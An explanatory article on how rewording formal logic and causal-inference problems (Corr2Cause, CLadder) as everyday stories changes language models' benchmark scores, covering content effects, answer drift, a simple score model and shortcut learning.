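# Rewording formal reasoning problems as everyday stories, and what it does to language models' scores

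## Formal problems and their everyday versions

A formal reasoning problem has an answer that follows from fixed rules, whatever its letters and symbols stand for. Researchers use such problems to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. A small example from propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if":

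> If P or Q, then R. R is false. What is Q?

Q is false. If Q were true, "P or Q" would be true as well, and the rule would then make R true, which it isn't. Now the same problem with weather in it:

> If it rains or snows overnight, the street is wet in the morning. The street is dry this morning. Did it snow overnight?

The answer is no, by the same steps, because replacing Q with snow doesn't change the logic. The problem in letters is called the *formal version*, the retelling is the *everyday version*, and turning a formal structure into sentences is *verbalisation*. *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a test built from problems like this one. One of its formal items gives the rule "(vxkgr or caunc) → ybyz", adds that ybyz is false, and asks whether caunc is true. The everyday version is about land uplift, erosion and steep mountains.

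A person who has never studied logic may answer the weather question at once, perhaps without using the rule. Something similar could be true of a language model, so researchers compare scores on the two versions.

### Why testers use symbols, and why they replace them

Stating a problem in symbols keeps world knowledge out of it. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) distinguishes two ways of arriving at a causal claim. People can learn from experience, as when they find that touching a hot stove burns, or they can apply formal rules, such as the rule that a correlation between any A and B does not by itself show that A causes B. A model that correctly answers that hot stoves cause burns may only be repeating a sentence from its training text, which is why some critics call language models "causal parrots". A problem stated in bare letters gives the model no such sentence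 to repeat. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the ideal of reasoning independently of content with the rule that "X is bigger than Y" implies "Y is smaller than X" for every X and Y.

Formal problems are also practical because a program can generate thousands of them and solve them exactly. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) does this for counting problems. Its generator writes each problem in a formal language, and a solver computes the answer before any model is given the question.

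One reason to reword formal problems as everyday stories is that few people bring language models a problem written in symbols. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025) describes the hope that someone with no training in computer science could explain a planning problem in plain words and get a good solution. The model would have to find the formal problem in the description, a step that a test in symbols leaves out.

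Rewording also guards against memorised answers. Models train on internet text, which includes test questions and their solutions, so a high score may reflect recall. This recall need not be word for word. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to associate "choosing k items from n" with a particular formula and fails when the problem adds another condition. Duchnowski and colleagues predict that a model that reasons should do about equally well on a textbook problem and its everyday version, while a model that recites should do better on the textbook version, because the solutions were published in that form.

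Rewording a formal problem as a story only partly prevents a model from relying on memory. The model may still recognise a well-known problem if the story keeps its numbers and answer. Formal versions also differ in how much they can prompt a model to recall. The string "vxkgr" has no familiar associations, while "colour the nodes of this graph" describes a standard problem in algorithms textbooks.

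### Three ways of writing the everyday version

With *fixed templates*, a researcher writes one sentence pattern for each kind of formal statement, and a program fills in the names. Jin's pattern for a direct cause yields sentences like "A directly causes B", which put the formal statement into words but add no everyday content. The patterns in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) have a little more story. A condition of the form "not a, or b" becomes "either Ann is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team". A program can turn each such sentence back into the original condition, so the rewording always preserves the logic, and producing another thousand items takes almost no extra work.

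The drawback of templates is stiff prose. For example, Zhou and colleagues' templates produce the question "How many different ways can we obtain the resulting objects?" Such text has low *surface realism*, meaning that its wording does not much resemble a situation from ordinary life. A template can also introduce the same ambiguity into every item it generates. In logic, "a or b" allows both to be true, but English speakers often take "either … or" to exclude that, and a reader who does so is solving a different problem.

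Hand-written settings read better. Duchnowski and colleagues start from graph coloring, the textbook problem of coloring the nodes of a network with as few colors as possible so that no two connected nodes share one. In one of their settings, the nodes are students, the connections are friendships, and a teacher wants to split the class into as few groups as possible without putting friends together. They then insert the same instance into both texts. With four nodes and connections 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4, two colors are enough (one for nodes 1 and 2, the other for 3 and 4), so the teacher needs only two groups.

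Writing stories by hand takes time, so there are usually few settings, and an oddity in one of them affects every item that uses it. The author also has to anticipate what readers will assume. In Duchnowski and colleagues' story, a teacher explains that the groups need not be the same size. The textbook version doesn't need this explanation, because readers expect school groups to be equal in size but don't expect each colour to be used equally often.

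The newest method is *rewriting by a language model, followed by checks*. Hua and colleagues had a model write a sentence for each variable, within a chosen subject area, and then join the sentences into a coherent problem. *From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to competition mathematics. The model first assigns each mathematical element to a real object, so that a variable x might become an initial number of barrels of oil, and then works out how the objects interact. This method produces varied, fluently written problems at a scale that no human author could match.

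It also gives errors. The model may drop a condition, or add a plausible one, or make the answer obvious. The worst outcome is *answer drift*, where the rewording changes the correct answer while the answer key stays the same. Most of the effort therefore goes into checking:

- Hua and colleagues had a model look for items that common sense alone could answer, for incoherent stories and for statements that are true in every case. Human reviewers then examined a sample. They left out history as a subject altogether, because its sentences tended to state known facts.
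- Cao and colleagues had experts write down the abstract problem afresh from the story, to see whether they got the original back.
- Es-sebbani and colleagues, who also tried this method, had a model recover the logical condition from each paragraph. A mismatch led to a new attempt, and after three failures to a template. About 95% of conditions passed first time.

A language model used as a checker may make the same misreading it is supposed to catch, and adding a proof checker does not remove this problem. *RePro* (2026) describes a method that rewrites mathematics problems and confirms their answers through proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. But a language model still judges whether the Lean statement means the same as the English one, and the paper describes that judgement as a filter that does not guarantee equivalence.

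All three methods aim to produce a *matched pair*, two versions of one problem with the same structure, numbers and correct answer. Psychologists have studied how people solve such pairs since the 1970s, calling them problem isomorphs. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for a fair rewrite that work well as a definition. The new text must keep the quantities, relations, constraints and goal, as well as the form and content of the correct answer. It also must not reveal anything a solver would have to work out, which is why the paper's rewriter never sees the answer.

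### Why the direction of the effect is hard to predict

The story version of a formal problem can be easier or harder than the original, even when the two are perfectly matched. It may be easier because it is more familiar, or harder because there is more to read.

Familiar content can reveal a problem's answer. In the weather problem, anyone who knows about snow will doubt that it fell on a street that is dry in the morning. This content is *congruent*, meaning that world knowledge supports the right answer. With *incongruent* content, world knowledge supports the wrong answer. Hua and colleagues' item about mountains is somewhat incongruent. It states that uplift or powerful erosion produces steep mountains and that an area has none, so it follows that powerful erosion has not shaped the area. But erosion also wears land flat, so a model that draws on geography may reject this conclusion.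 *Nonsense* content uses invented words in place of real things, so world knowledge doesn't support any answer. A *content effect* occurs when the believability of the content changes how people or models judge a problem whose logic has stayed the same. Psychologists documented this in people, as belief bias, long before anyone tested a language model for it.

Content can matter for reasons other than belief. Names and roles may help a model tell the parts of a problem apart, whereas strings like "vxkgr" and "caunc" are easy to confuse. A story can also hinder *problem recognition*, which means identifying a problem as a known type and reusing the known method or answer. A model that has seen graph coloring explained many times may start on a standard method when it reads "nodes" and "colors", but not when it reads about students and friendships. Finally, a story takes more work to read,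 because the solver has to extract the relations before using them.

Several of these can act on the same item, and presumably with different strength in different models.

### A simple model of the score

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a model reasons its way to the correct answer with probability r. Otherwise it guesses from world knowledge, and the guess matches the answer key with probability g. Then

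score = r + (1 − r)g

For a yes/no question, g is about 0.5 when the content gives no hint, higher when it is congruent, and lower when it is incongruent.

| Content | g | Score if r = 0.6 | Score if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| No hint | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.975 |
| Incongruent | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.955 |

When r is 0.6, the same level of reasoning produces three quite different scores. A tester would conclude that everyday wording helps the model reason if they used only the congruent stories, or that it hinders reasoning if they used only the incongruent ones. When r is 0.95, the scores are nearly equal because the model guesses so rarely that the content has little effect.

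A model can score higher on the everyday version of a problem even though it reasons successfully less often. Suppose r, the rate of successful reasoning, is 0.7 on the formal version and 0.5 on a congruent story. If the model's other answers are right 50% of the time on the formal version and 90% of the time on the story, its formal score is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 and its everyday score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

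Testing both congruent and incongruent items helps recover r. If belief moves g equally far from 0.5 in each direction, to 0.9 on congruent items and 0.1 on incongruent ones, the two scores add up to 1 + r. In the table, 0.96 + 0.64 = 1.60, so r = 0.6.

Many problems ask for a number instead of a yes or no. If the answer can be anything from 0 to 999, world knowledge will almost never produce it, so g is close to zero. A model can still answer correctly without reasoning if it has memorized the answer. Suppose r is 0.6 on both versions and, when reasoning fails, the model reproduces the published answer half the time from the formal wording and never from the story. It scores 0.80 on the formal version and 0.60 on the story, again with no difference in reasoning.

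The model has a precedent in psychology. *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets* (Winiger, Singmann and Kellen, 2018) uses a version of it for people judging logical arguments, in which believability can affect how people guess. The model assumes that reasoning never leads to a wrong answer, so every error is an unlucky guess. That is doubtful for language models, which can make a mistake partway through a long derivation. Psychologists also disagree about whether believable content changes only the guessing or r as well. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) uses a rival model with no separate guessing stage, in which each argument has some strength on a continuous scale and people accept those above a threshold. Believable content may simply lower the threshold, which can look like a change in reasoning ability when only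 raw acceptance rates are compared. So r and g are best used to show which explanations a difference in scores leaves open, not to describe what happens inside a language model.

### Measuring the difference

The *rewording gap* is accuracy on the formal version minus accuracy on the everyday version, in percentage points. A positive gap means the everyday version was harder. For example, a model that solves 80% of the formal items and 60% of their everyday versions has a gap of 20 points.

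The relative change is the difference divided by the formal score. For the same model it is 20/80, a fall of 25%. The two measures differ most when scores are low. On an exam of 30 problems, losing a single problem, from two correct answers to one, is a gap of 3.3 points but a relative fall of 50%. Published tables use both measures. Cao and colleagues print relative changes in brackets beside their scores, while Duchnowski and colleagues print the everyday score minus the formal score in points, so the number is negative when the story is harder.

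Matched pairs allow a more detailed comparison because each problem appears in both versions. If a model solves 20 of 100 problems only in the formal version and 8 only in the everyday version, its formal score is 12 points higher. McNemar's test, which Zhang and colleagues use for such comparisons, ignores the 72 pairs with the same result in both versions and checks whether the 20–8 split could be due to chance. If each of those 28 pairs were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The gap alone also doesn't show how many answers changed. If the model had solved 14 problems only in the formal version and 14 only in the everyday version, the gap would be zero even though the wording had made a difference to 28 of the 100 problems.

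## Ice cream sales and junk food: inferring causes from correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test of whether language models can tell when a set of correlations justifies a causal conclusion. Each item lists which of the variables A, B, C and so on correlate and makes a causal claim about two of them, and the model answers whether the claim follows. An appendix describes an everyday version that replaces the letters with things like ice cream sales and obesity. The paper gives no scores from which to calculate a rewording gap, but its stories show how a retelling that looks harmless can change the right answer.

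### How a Corr2Cause problem is made

The construction starts from causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. No path of arrows may lead back to where it started. A program lists every such graph with two to six variables and discards copies that differ only in how the variables are labeled. That leaves 6 graphs with three variables and 5,984 with six.

Next, the program works out which variables would correlate if a given graph were true. Two variables correlate if one causes the other, directly or through a chain, or if they have a common cause. A common effect does not make them correlate. Rain and a lawn sprinkler on a timer both make the grass wet, but knowing that it rained doesn't tell you whether the sprinkler ran. A correlation can disappear when you hold a third variable fixed. If A causes C and C causes B, then A and B correlate overall,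 but they are "independent given C", meaning they don't correlate among cases that all have the same value of C.

Different graphs can imply exactly the same facts, and then no amount of correlational data will tell them apart. The program puts such graphs in one group. With three variables there are five groups, shown here with one choice of letters for each:

| Graphs in the group | What the premise states |
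|---|---|
| No arrows | All three variables are independent |
| One arrow, between A and C | A and C correlate; B is independent of both |
| A → C → B, A ← C ← B, or A ← C → B | A and C correlate; B and C correlate; A and B are independent given C |
| A → C ← B | A and C correlate; B and C correlate; A and B are independent |
| Arrows between all three pairs | Every pair correlates |

The program then attaches six hypotheses to each pair of variables: the first causes the second directly, the first causes the second only indirectly, the same two with the roles swapped, the pair has a common effect, and the pair has a common cause. A hypothesis counts as valid only if it is true in every graph of the group. For example, "A directly causes C" is invalid when A and B are independent given C, because C might be the cause of A. It is valid when A and B are simply independent, because only A →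 C ← B fits those facts. This pattern, called a *collider*, is the only three-variable pattern that makes any hypothesis valid, and it supplies 3 valid hypotheses out of 90. With two variables, none are valid.

Fixed templates turn all this into English. The premise opens with "Suppose there is a closed system of 3 variables", meaning there are no hidden variables. Next come short sentences such as "A correlates with C" and "A is independent of B", followed by a hypothesis such as "A directly causes C". The full set has 207,972 items, of which 18.57% are valid. Nearly all the items have six variables.

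### Scores from 2023 to 2026

A model that always answered no would be right on about 85% of the test items, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Jin and colleagues rank models by F1 instead. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of valid hypotheses to which it answers yes):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Always answering no gets an F1 score of 0 out of 100. Always answering yes gets 26, because its recall is 100 but its precision is about 15. GPT-4 scored 29.08 in 2023, which is hardly better than always answering yes. It also rejected every hypothesis of direct causation in the test, including the valid ones. The best of the 17 models scored 33.38. It was much smaller than GPT-4 and was built to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

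The best model fine-tuned (trained further) on Corr2Cause's own items scored 94.74, but scores fell sharply when Jin and colleagues changed the test's wording without changing its logic. When they renamed the letters, so that A, B, C became Z, Y, X, GPT2-Large fell 62.30 points, from 94.29 to 31.99. Rephrasing the hypotheses, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects", lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by up to 40.68 points. The models had apparently learned cues in the text, since phrases such as "a cause for" and "for D" occurred more often with one answer than with the other. Neither change added everyday content, so if a fine-tuned model failed on a story about ice cream, the change in wording alone could be the reason.

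More recent models do much better without any such training, at least when they write out long reasoning before answering. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested two such models on the full test set. They prompted each model to apply the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for recovering a causal graph from correlations. The algorithm links every pair of variables, removes the link between any two that are independent (outright or given others), finds the colliders, and then directs as many of the remaining links as it can. DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.57 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.28. With a separate prompt for each stage, their scores rose to 79.83 and 83.83.

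In *Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025), the open model Qwen3-32B scored only 32.71 when asked for just a yes or no. Having the model first build a graph of the stated correlations raised its score to 48.26. Some of the difference between the two papers' scores is therefore probably due to the prompts.

Scores of around 30 were still common in 2026. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report scores between 22.4 and 34.5 for five open models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. After they trained three of the five on their own causal questions, those three scored between 35.4 and 47.7. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) extends the test to between 7 and 24 variables, and performance drops as the number grows. But o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025 and the other models are fairly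 small, so none of these figures is a good guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar also scored each stage separately. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made almost no mistakes in identifying the linked variables from the premise or in finding the colliders. Most of their errors came later, when they worked out the direction of the remaining links and judged the hypothesis. These models already read the formal premise well, and a story could make that harder.

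### GPT-4's everyday stories

To make the everyday version, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4 a formal item and asked it to "provide a real-world example instantiating this phenomenon". GPT-4 had to return a premise, a hypothesis and an explanation of how the two were related. It wrote about 200 stories this way.

The formal item in GPT-4's prompt included the answer, that is, whether the hypothesis follows. The obvious way to do the task well is then to choose a real case where the claim is true or false to match the answer. Zhang and colleagues' rule that a rewriter should never see the answer would have prevented this.

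The resulting set differs from the formal one in several ways at once:

| | Formal items | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 207,972 (1,162 for testing) | 204 (102 for testing, 102 for development) |
| Valid hypotheses | 18.57% | 1.67% |
| Average premise | 424 tokens | 65 tokens |

(Tokens are the words and word fragments in which a model reads text.)

Most of this probably comes from the size of the problems. Formal premises average 52 tokens with three variables and 435 with six, so stories of 65 tokens can't involve many variables. GPT-4 may have received only the smallest problems, since there are 204 stories and the benchmark's first release had exactly 204 items with two or three variables (102 distinct items, each in two equivalent forms).

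A higher score on the stories could therefore mean only that they were easier problems. F1 would also distort the comparison, because it depends on the share of hypotheses that are valid. Answering by coin flip gives a recall of 50% and a precision equal to that share, so F1 is about 27 when 18.57% are valid and about 3 when 1.67% are. Since 1.67% of 204 stories is only three or four, one lucky yes would change F1 a lot. Accuracy would be no better, since always answering no would be right on 98% of the stories.

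Comparing each story with the formal item it came from would avoid these problems, if both had the same correct answer. Jin and colleagues don't report how any model did on the stories, but they print two of them in full next to their formal originals.

### Ice cream and swimming pools

The formal version of the first story has two variables, A and B, in a closed system. They correlate, and the hypothesis is that A directly affects B. Two causal graphs fit this correlation, A → B and B → A. The hypothesis is true in only one of them, so it is invalid.

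GPT-4 turned A into ice cream sales and B into swimming pool attendance. It kept the right answer and the statement that these two variables form a closed system, but its explanation was that a third variable, such as hot weather, could be raising both. That would be a reasonable explanation for real ice cream sales. Here, the closed system rules out a third variable, so if ice cream sales and pool attendance correlate, one must cause the other.

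"Invalid" is still correct, because the causation could run the other way. Perhaps people go to the pool and then buy ice cream there. A solver who reasons about hot weather and one who reasons about the direction of causation both answer no, so they get the same yes/no score.

One of the six hypotheses that the benchmark attaches to every pair of variables is that the two have a common cause. Everyday knowledge strongly suggests that this is true of ice cream and swimming pools. But the correct answer in a closed system of two variables is no, because there is no third variable to be the cause. The story as printed has congruent content, but changing only its hypothesis to this one would make it incongruent.

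### Junk food, television and obesity

The second story is based on a collider. In the formal version, A and B each correlate with C, A is independent of B, and the system is closed. The hypothesis is that A directly affects C.

Since A and B are independent, there is no arrow between them. A and C must be linked, and so must B and C. That leaves four ways to direct the two links:

- A → C → B: A would affect B through C, so A and B would correlate.
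- A ← C ← B: B would affect A through C, so they would correlate again.
- A ← C → B: C would be a common cause of A and B, and they would correlate.
- A → C ← B: A and B would have only a common effect, so they would be independent.

Only the last fits, and in it A directly causes C. The hypothesis is valid.

In GPT-4's story, A is eating junk food, B is watching television and C is obesity. Junk food and television each correlate with obesity but are independent of each other. The hypothesis is that eating junk food directly affects obesity, and the answer is again "valid". But this story begins "Let's consider three factors" and omits the condition that the system is closed.

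The argument above needs that clause because, without it, a fourth factor may be involved. Suppose that stress makes people eat junk food and also makes them gain weight by some other route, such as poor sleep, while junk food has no effect on weight. Suppose too that television causes obesity and has nothing to do with stress. Junk food and obesity then correlate because both depend on stress, and television and obesity correlate because one causes the other. Junk food and television are independent because neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Every statement in the story is true, but the hypothesis is false. Leaving out the clause therefore causes answer drift, because the hypothesis no longer follows from the premise.

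We can still conclude that obesity doesn't make people eat junk food, because whatever connects television with obesity would then connect television with junk food as well. Some algorithms can infer causes even when there may be hidden common causes, and Jin and colleagues suggest basing a harder benchmark on one of them. Given these three facts, such an algorithm would rule out obesity as a cause of eating junk food or watching television, but would leave open whether junk food causes obesity.

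GPT-4's explanation doesn't contain the collider argument. It restates the correlations and the independence and concludes that they support the hypothesis. Most readers would agree with the conclusion anyway, because they already believe that junk food makes people gain weight. (They might be more doubtful about the premise, since plenty of people snack in front of the television.)

World knowledge therefore suggests the listed answer in both stories, so g is high in the simple model of the score. A language model could get both right with no ability to infer causes. On the junk food story it would even do better than a careful solver, who would notice the missing clause, answer no, and lose the point. GPT-4 in 2023 rejected all formal claims of direct causation. If it had accepted the junk food claim because of world knowledge, its score would have gone up with no improvement in its reasoning.

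### Step-by-step prompting on the two stories

Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried the two stories on a model. Their paper, *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, presents PC-SubQ, a method that splits the PC algorithm into eight fixed questions. The first asks the model to link all the variables, and the second to remove links between independent ones. The next four ask it to find colliders and draw their arrows, the seventh asks it to direct other links, and the last asks about the hypothesis. Each question comes with worked examples, and the model is usually given the answers to earlier questions but not the reasoning behind them.

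On the formal items, this helped all five models that Sgouritsa and colleagues tested. F1 for Google's PaLM 2 rose to 64, from 30 with ordinary worked examples. Matching the wording of the examples to the test also mattered little. When the researchers renamed the letters in the worked examples but left the test items alone, PaLM 2's score did not fall.

They then ran PaLM 2 on the ice cream and junk food stories, with worked examples that still contained only letters. It gave the listed answer to both. On the ice cream story, its reasoning was better than GPT-4's original explanation. It linked ice cream sales with pool attendance and rejected the hypothesis because it found nothing that would give the link a direction. It didn't mention the weather.

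The junk food result is harder to interpret. PaLM 2 removed the link between junk food and television, which makes obesity a collider, and accepted the hypothesis. But the PC algorithm assumes there are no hidden common causes, and the story leaves that assumption out. A model that follows the algorithm therefore reaches the answer to the formal problem, which the story's text doesn't support.

Two stories are also very few, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Sgouritsa and colleagues used these two because no others were available. They add that with real variable names "it may be non trivial to determine" whether a model has used formal reasoning or common sense. PaLM 2's written steps follow the algorithm, which is some evidence for formal reasoning. Stronger evidence would require stories in which the algorithm and common sense give different answers, such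 as ice cream sales with the common-cause hypothesis.

### Larger tests with real variable names

For *C²P*, Bagheri, Alinejad and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a somewhat larger set of 30 stories on subjects such as medicine, economics and marketing, with 15 valid and 15 invalid hypotheses. They also tested models on a selection of formal Corr2Cause items, half valid and half invalid. Accuracy is a reasonable measure here because both sets are evenly split. C²P is another prompting method based on the PC algorithm.

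| Model | Formal items, accuracy | Stories, correct out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 12 (40%) |
| GPT-4 | 55.0% | 14 (47%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54.2% | 14 (47%) |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 17 (57%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B with C²P | 81.7% | 23 (77%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo with C²P | 91.7% | 27 (90%) |

In every row, scores were about 2 to 12 points lower on the stories than on the formal items. This is weak evidence that the stories are harder. With 30 stories, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and all six rows use the same stories, so a few odd ones would affect every model. The stories also aren't retellings of the formal items they are compared with. Without C²P, the models scored close to chance on both sets, which leaves little room for wording to make a difference.

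The answer key may also be wrong. The example story that Bagheri and colleagues print, the junk food one, again leaves out the closed system. If their other valid stories leave it out too, some of the answers counted as errors are correct. GPT-4 Turbo without C²P answered no to 9 of the 15 valid stories, which is the right answer for a story like the junk food one. C²P would hide the flaw because it makes the same assumption about hidden causes as the PC algorithm.

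Dai and colleagues made a far larger comparison, but with a different kind of causal question. Their items give a causal graph and a set of probabilities, much like those in the earlier benchmark CLadder, and most ask for a calculated number. To create the everyday version, one language model matches each variable to something in a news, Wikipedia or story-summary passage, and a second rewrites the problem as a story with the same probabilities. Qwen3-8B answered 35.4% of the symbolic questions correctly and 19.8% of the everyday ones, a rewording gap of 15.6 points. World knowledge is little help in guessing a calculated probability, so these stories don't give models the advantage that the junk food story does.

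The everyday content probably doesn't explain that gap. Dai and colleagues also wrote a third version as Python programs with meaningless variable names and no everyday content, and Qwen3-8B scored even lower on it, at 16.1%. Neither the program nor the narrative states the causal graph as openly as the symbolic version does, so the solver has to work it out first, which may explain the lower scores. The comparison is imperfect because the questions in the three versions come from the same distribution of causal structures but are not matched one to one. A training experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B fits the same explanation. Training on a single version raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points on that version, but only 7.6 points on the other two.

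## Causal questions in sensible, contrary and nonsensical stories

CLadder, a benchmark that Jin, Chen and colleagues published in 2023, varies the subject of a causal problem while keeping its structure the same. Some of its stories are ordinary, some have absurd causes or effects, and some use made-up words for everything. CLadder gives the model a causal graph, usually with some probabilities, and the model has to work out what follows from them, whereas in Corr2Cause it has to infer causes from correlations.

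### How a CLadder item is made

A program chooses a causal graph, a type of question and a set of probabilities. It computes the answer by formula and writes the problem out from sentence templates. The questions are of three kinds, which correspond to the rungs of the "ladder of causation" proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, illustrates them with coffee and exam results, roughly as follows:

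| Kind | Example | Questions in CLadder |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do students who drink more coffee get better marks? | 3,160 |
| Intervention | Would marks improve if we made students drink coffee? | 3,160 |
| Counterfactual | Bob drank coffee and got 85%. Would he have done worse without it? | 3,792 |

Each item opens with an instruction to imagine a self-contained world with no unmentioned causes. GPT-4 left this condition out of its junk food story.

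One intervention question, which Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, print in full, is about patients and a drug:

| | Low cholesterol | Has a sister |
|---|---|---|
| Patients not assigned the drug | 71% | 48% |
| Patients assigned the drug | 76% | 8% |

Will having a sister increase the chance of low cholesterol? In the ordinary version of this story, assignment to the drug makes patients take it, and taking it affects their cholesterol. Here "having a sister" stands where "taking the drug" would be. The graph also contains an unobserved factor that affects both sisters and cholesterol, so comparing patients who have sisters with patients who don't could mislead. But assignment affects cholesterol only through sisters, so its effect on cholesterol can be divided by its effect on sisters:

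effect of a sister = (0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = 0.05 / (−0.40) = −0.125

Assignment lowers the chance of having a sister by 40 percentage points and raises the chance of low cholesterol by 5. Having a sister must therefore make low cholesterol less likely, by 12.5 points if the effect is the same for everyone, so the answer is no.

### Three kinds of content

Jin, Chen and colleagues call their ordinary stories "commonsensical". A typical one is about smoking, tar deposits and cancer. To make an "anti-commonsensical" story, the program replaces either the effect with something unusual, such as ear shape, or the cause with something irrelevant, such as playing card games or having a sister. In the "nonsensical" stories, every variable is an invented word, so zory might affect gwet.

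The contrary stories are not simply incongruent, because everyday knowledge supports the right answer to some of their questions and the wrong answer to others. It suggests that having a sister has no effect on cholesterol, so the answer to the question above should be no, which is correct. If the question were whether having a sister *decreases* the chance of low cholesterol, everyday knowledge would still suggest no, but the correct answer would be yes.

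An item in *CausalEval* (2024) works the same way. In its story, a full moon affects the weather and a sprinkler, which both affect whether the ground is wet. The ground is wet 38% of the time without a full moon and 43% of the time with one. The question is whether the full moon "negatively" affects the ground through the weather and the sprinkler. The correct answer is no, because the effect is an increase of 5 percentage points. Someone who ignored the numbers and answered no because the moon can't wet the ground would also be right.

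Similar wording causes trouble in an ordinary story that Dai and colleagues single out as ambiguous. The probability of a prisoner's death is 30% when the captain releases prisoners and 69% when he executes them, and the question is whether there is a "negative" effect on the prisoner. If a negative effect is one that lowers the probability of death, the answer is no, but most readers would think that being executed affects a prisoner negatively. Invented words avoid this problem because readers have no prior opinion about what is bad for a "gwet".

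### Accuracy by type of content

Vamosi gives GPT-4's original results alongside those of two open models from 2025. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on a larger release of CLadder. Two sets in this release, labeled easy and hard, have real-world variables without the absurd replacements.

| Model | Sensible | Contrary | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|
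| GPT-4 (2023) | 62.3% | 60.5% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4 with a step-by-step causal prompt (2023) | 69.3% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version (2025) | 77.6% | 79.4% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 85.0% | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning (2026) | 94.2% (easy), 94.5% (hard) | 95.2% | 94.1% |

For comparison, three trained graduate students averaged 94.8% on 100 questions in an earlier study that Vamosi cites.

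Content makes little difference in any row. If we treat the invented-word stories as the formal version and the sensible ones as the everyday version, the rewording gap is 0.8 points for GPT-4, −1.9 for Qwen3 and about zero for GPT-5.5. Vamosi's prompt warned the models that answers might go against common sense, which could have reduced the effect of content on the two open models.

But equal averages don't prove that a model ignores its beliefs. A model might reason successfully on 60% of questions and otherwise assume that absurd causes have no effect. On contrary stories, it would correctly answer every question whose answer is no and 60% of those whose answer is yes, averaging 80% if the two are equally common. On stories with invented words, it would have no beliefs to use when its reasoning failed, so it would guess on the remaining 40%, get half of those right, and also average 80%.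 To detect the effect, a tester would have to score the yes and no questions separately, then do the same for the invented words in case the model simply prefers one answer.

*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) presents a later benchmark with similar items and an answer key that includes the size of the effect. In one item, the chance of a high "sxxy" is 78.73% when the invented variable "nvcm" is low and 81.73% when it is high, so changing nvcm to low has an effect of −0.03. A model can't produce that number from belief alone.

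GPT-5.5's scores on the easy and hard sets allow a better comparison. According to Clarke and colleagues, each causal effect in the easy set has a consistent direction, and the hard set reverses it. If the easy directions are the ones people expect, which seems likely, then belief favors the right answer in the easy set and the wrong one in the hard set. If guesses are right half the time, a score of 94% means that r, the rate of successful reasoning, is about 0.88. If belief instead made g, the chance that a guess is right, 0.9 on the easy set and 0.1 on the hard set, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 99% and 89%. It scored 0.3 points higher on the hard set, so it can't have relied much on its beliefs about smoking or vaccines.

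### Could the models be using shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues doubt that high scores on CLadder reflect causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as question length, the first two probabilities and whether the word "increase" appears, and it was right 87% of the time. Many intervention questions can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. (This rule gives the wrong answer on the sister question, since 76% is more than 71%.) Copies of CLadder are common online, so language models may have picked up such patterns in training.

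The models' scores on CLadder's "collider bias" questions count against this explanation. In these questions, two causes have a common effect. For example, talent and hard work both help students get into elite institutions, the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students, and the question is whether talent affects hard work. The answer to such questions is always no, or always yes if the question is whether one cause does *not* affect the other. The random forest got every one right. GPT-5.5 got 57% when it answered immediately, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% even with reasoning. If these models had learned CLadder's patterns, they should have learned this one, which is about the easiest. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81% to 95%, which a memorized pattern wouldn't explain.

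Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal graph lowered five recent models' scores by 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed one or all of the given probabilities, making the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts in the data. World knowledge is another possible reason, because they generated these questions with CLadder's settings for ordinary stories, and a model could use the fact that smoking causes cancer to answer without the percentages. Repeating the deletions on invented-word stories would help distinguish these explanations, because those stories would keep CLadder's patterns but make world knowledge useless.

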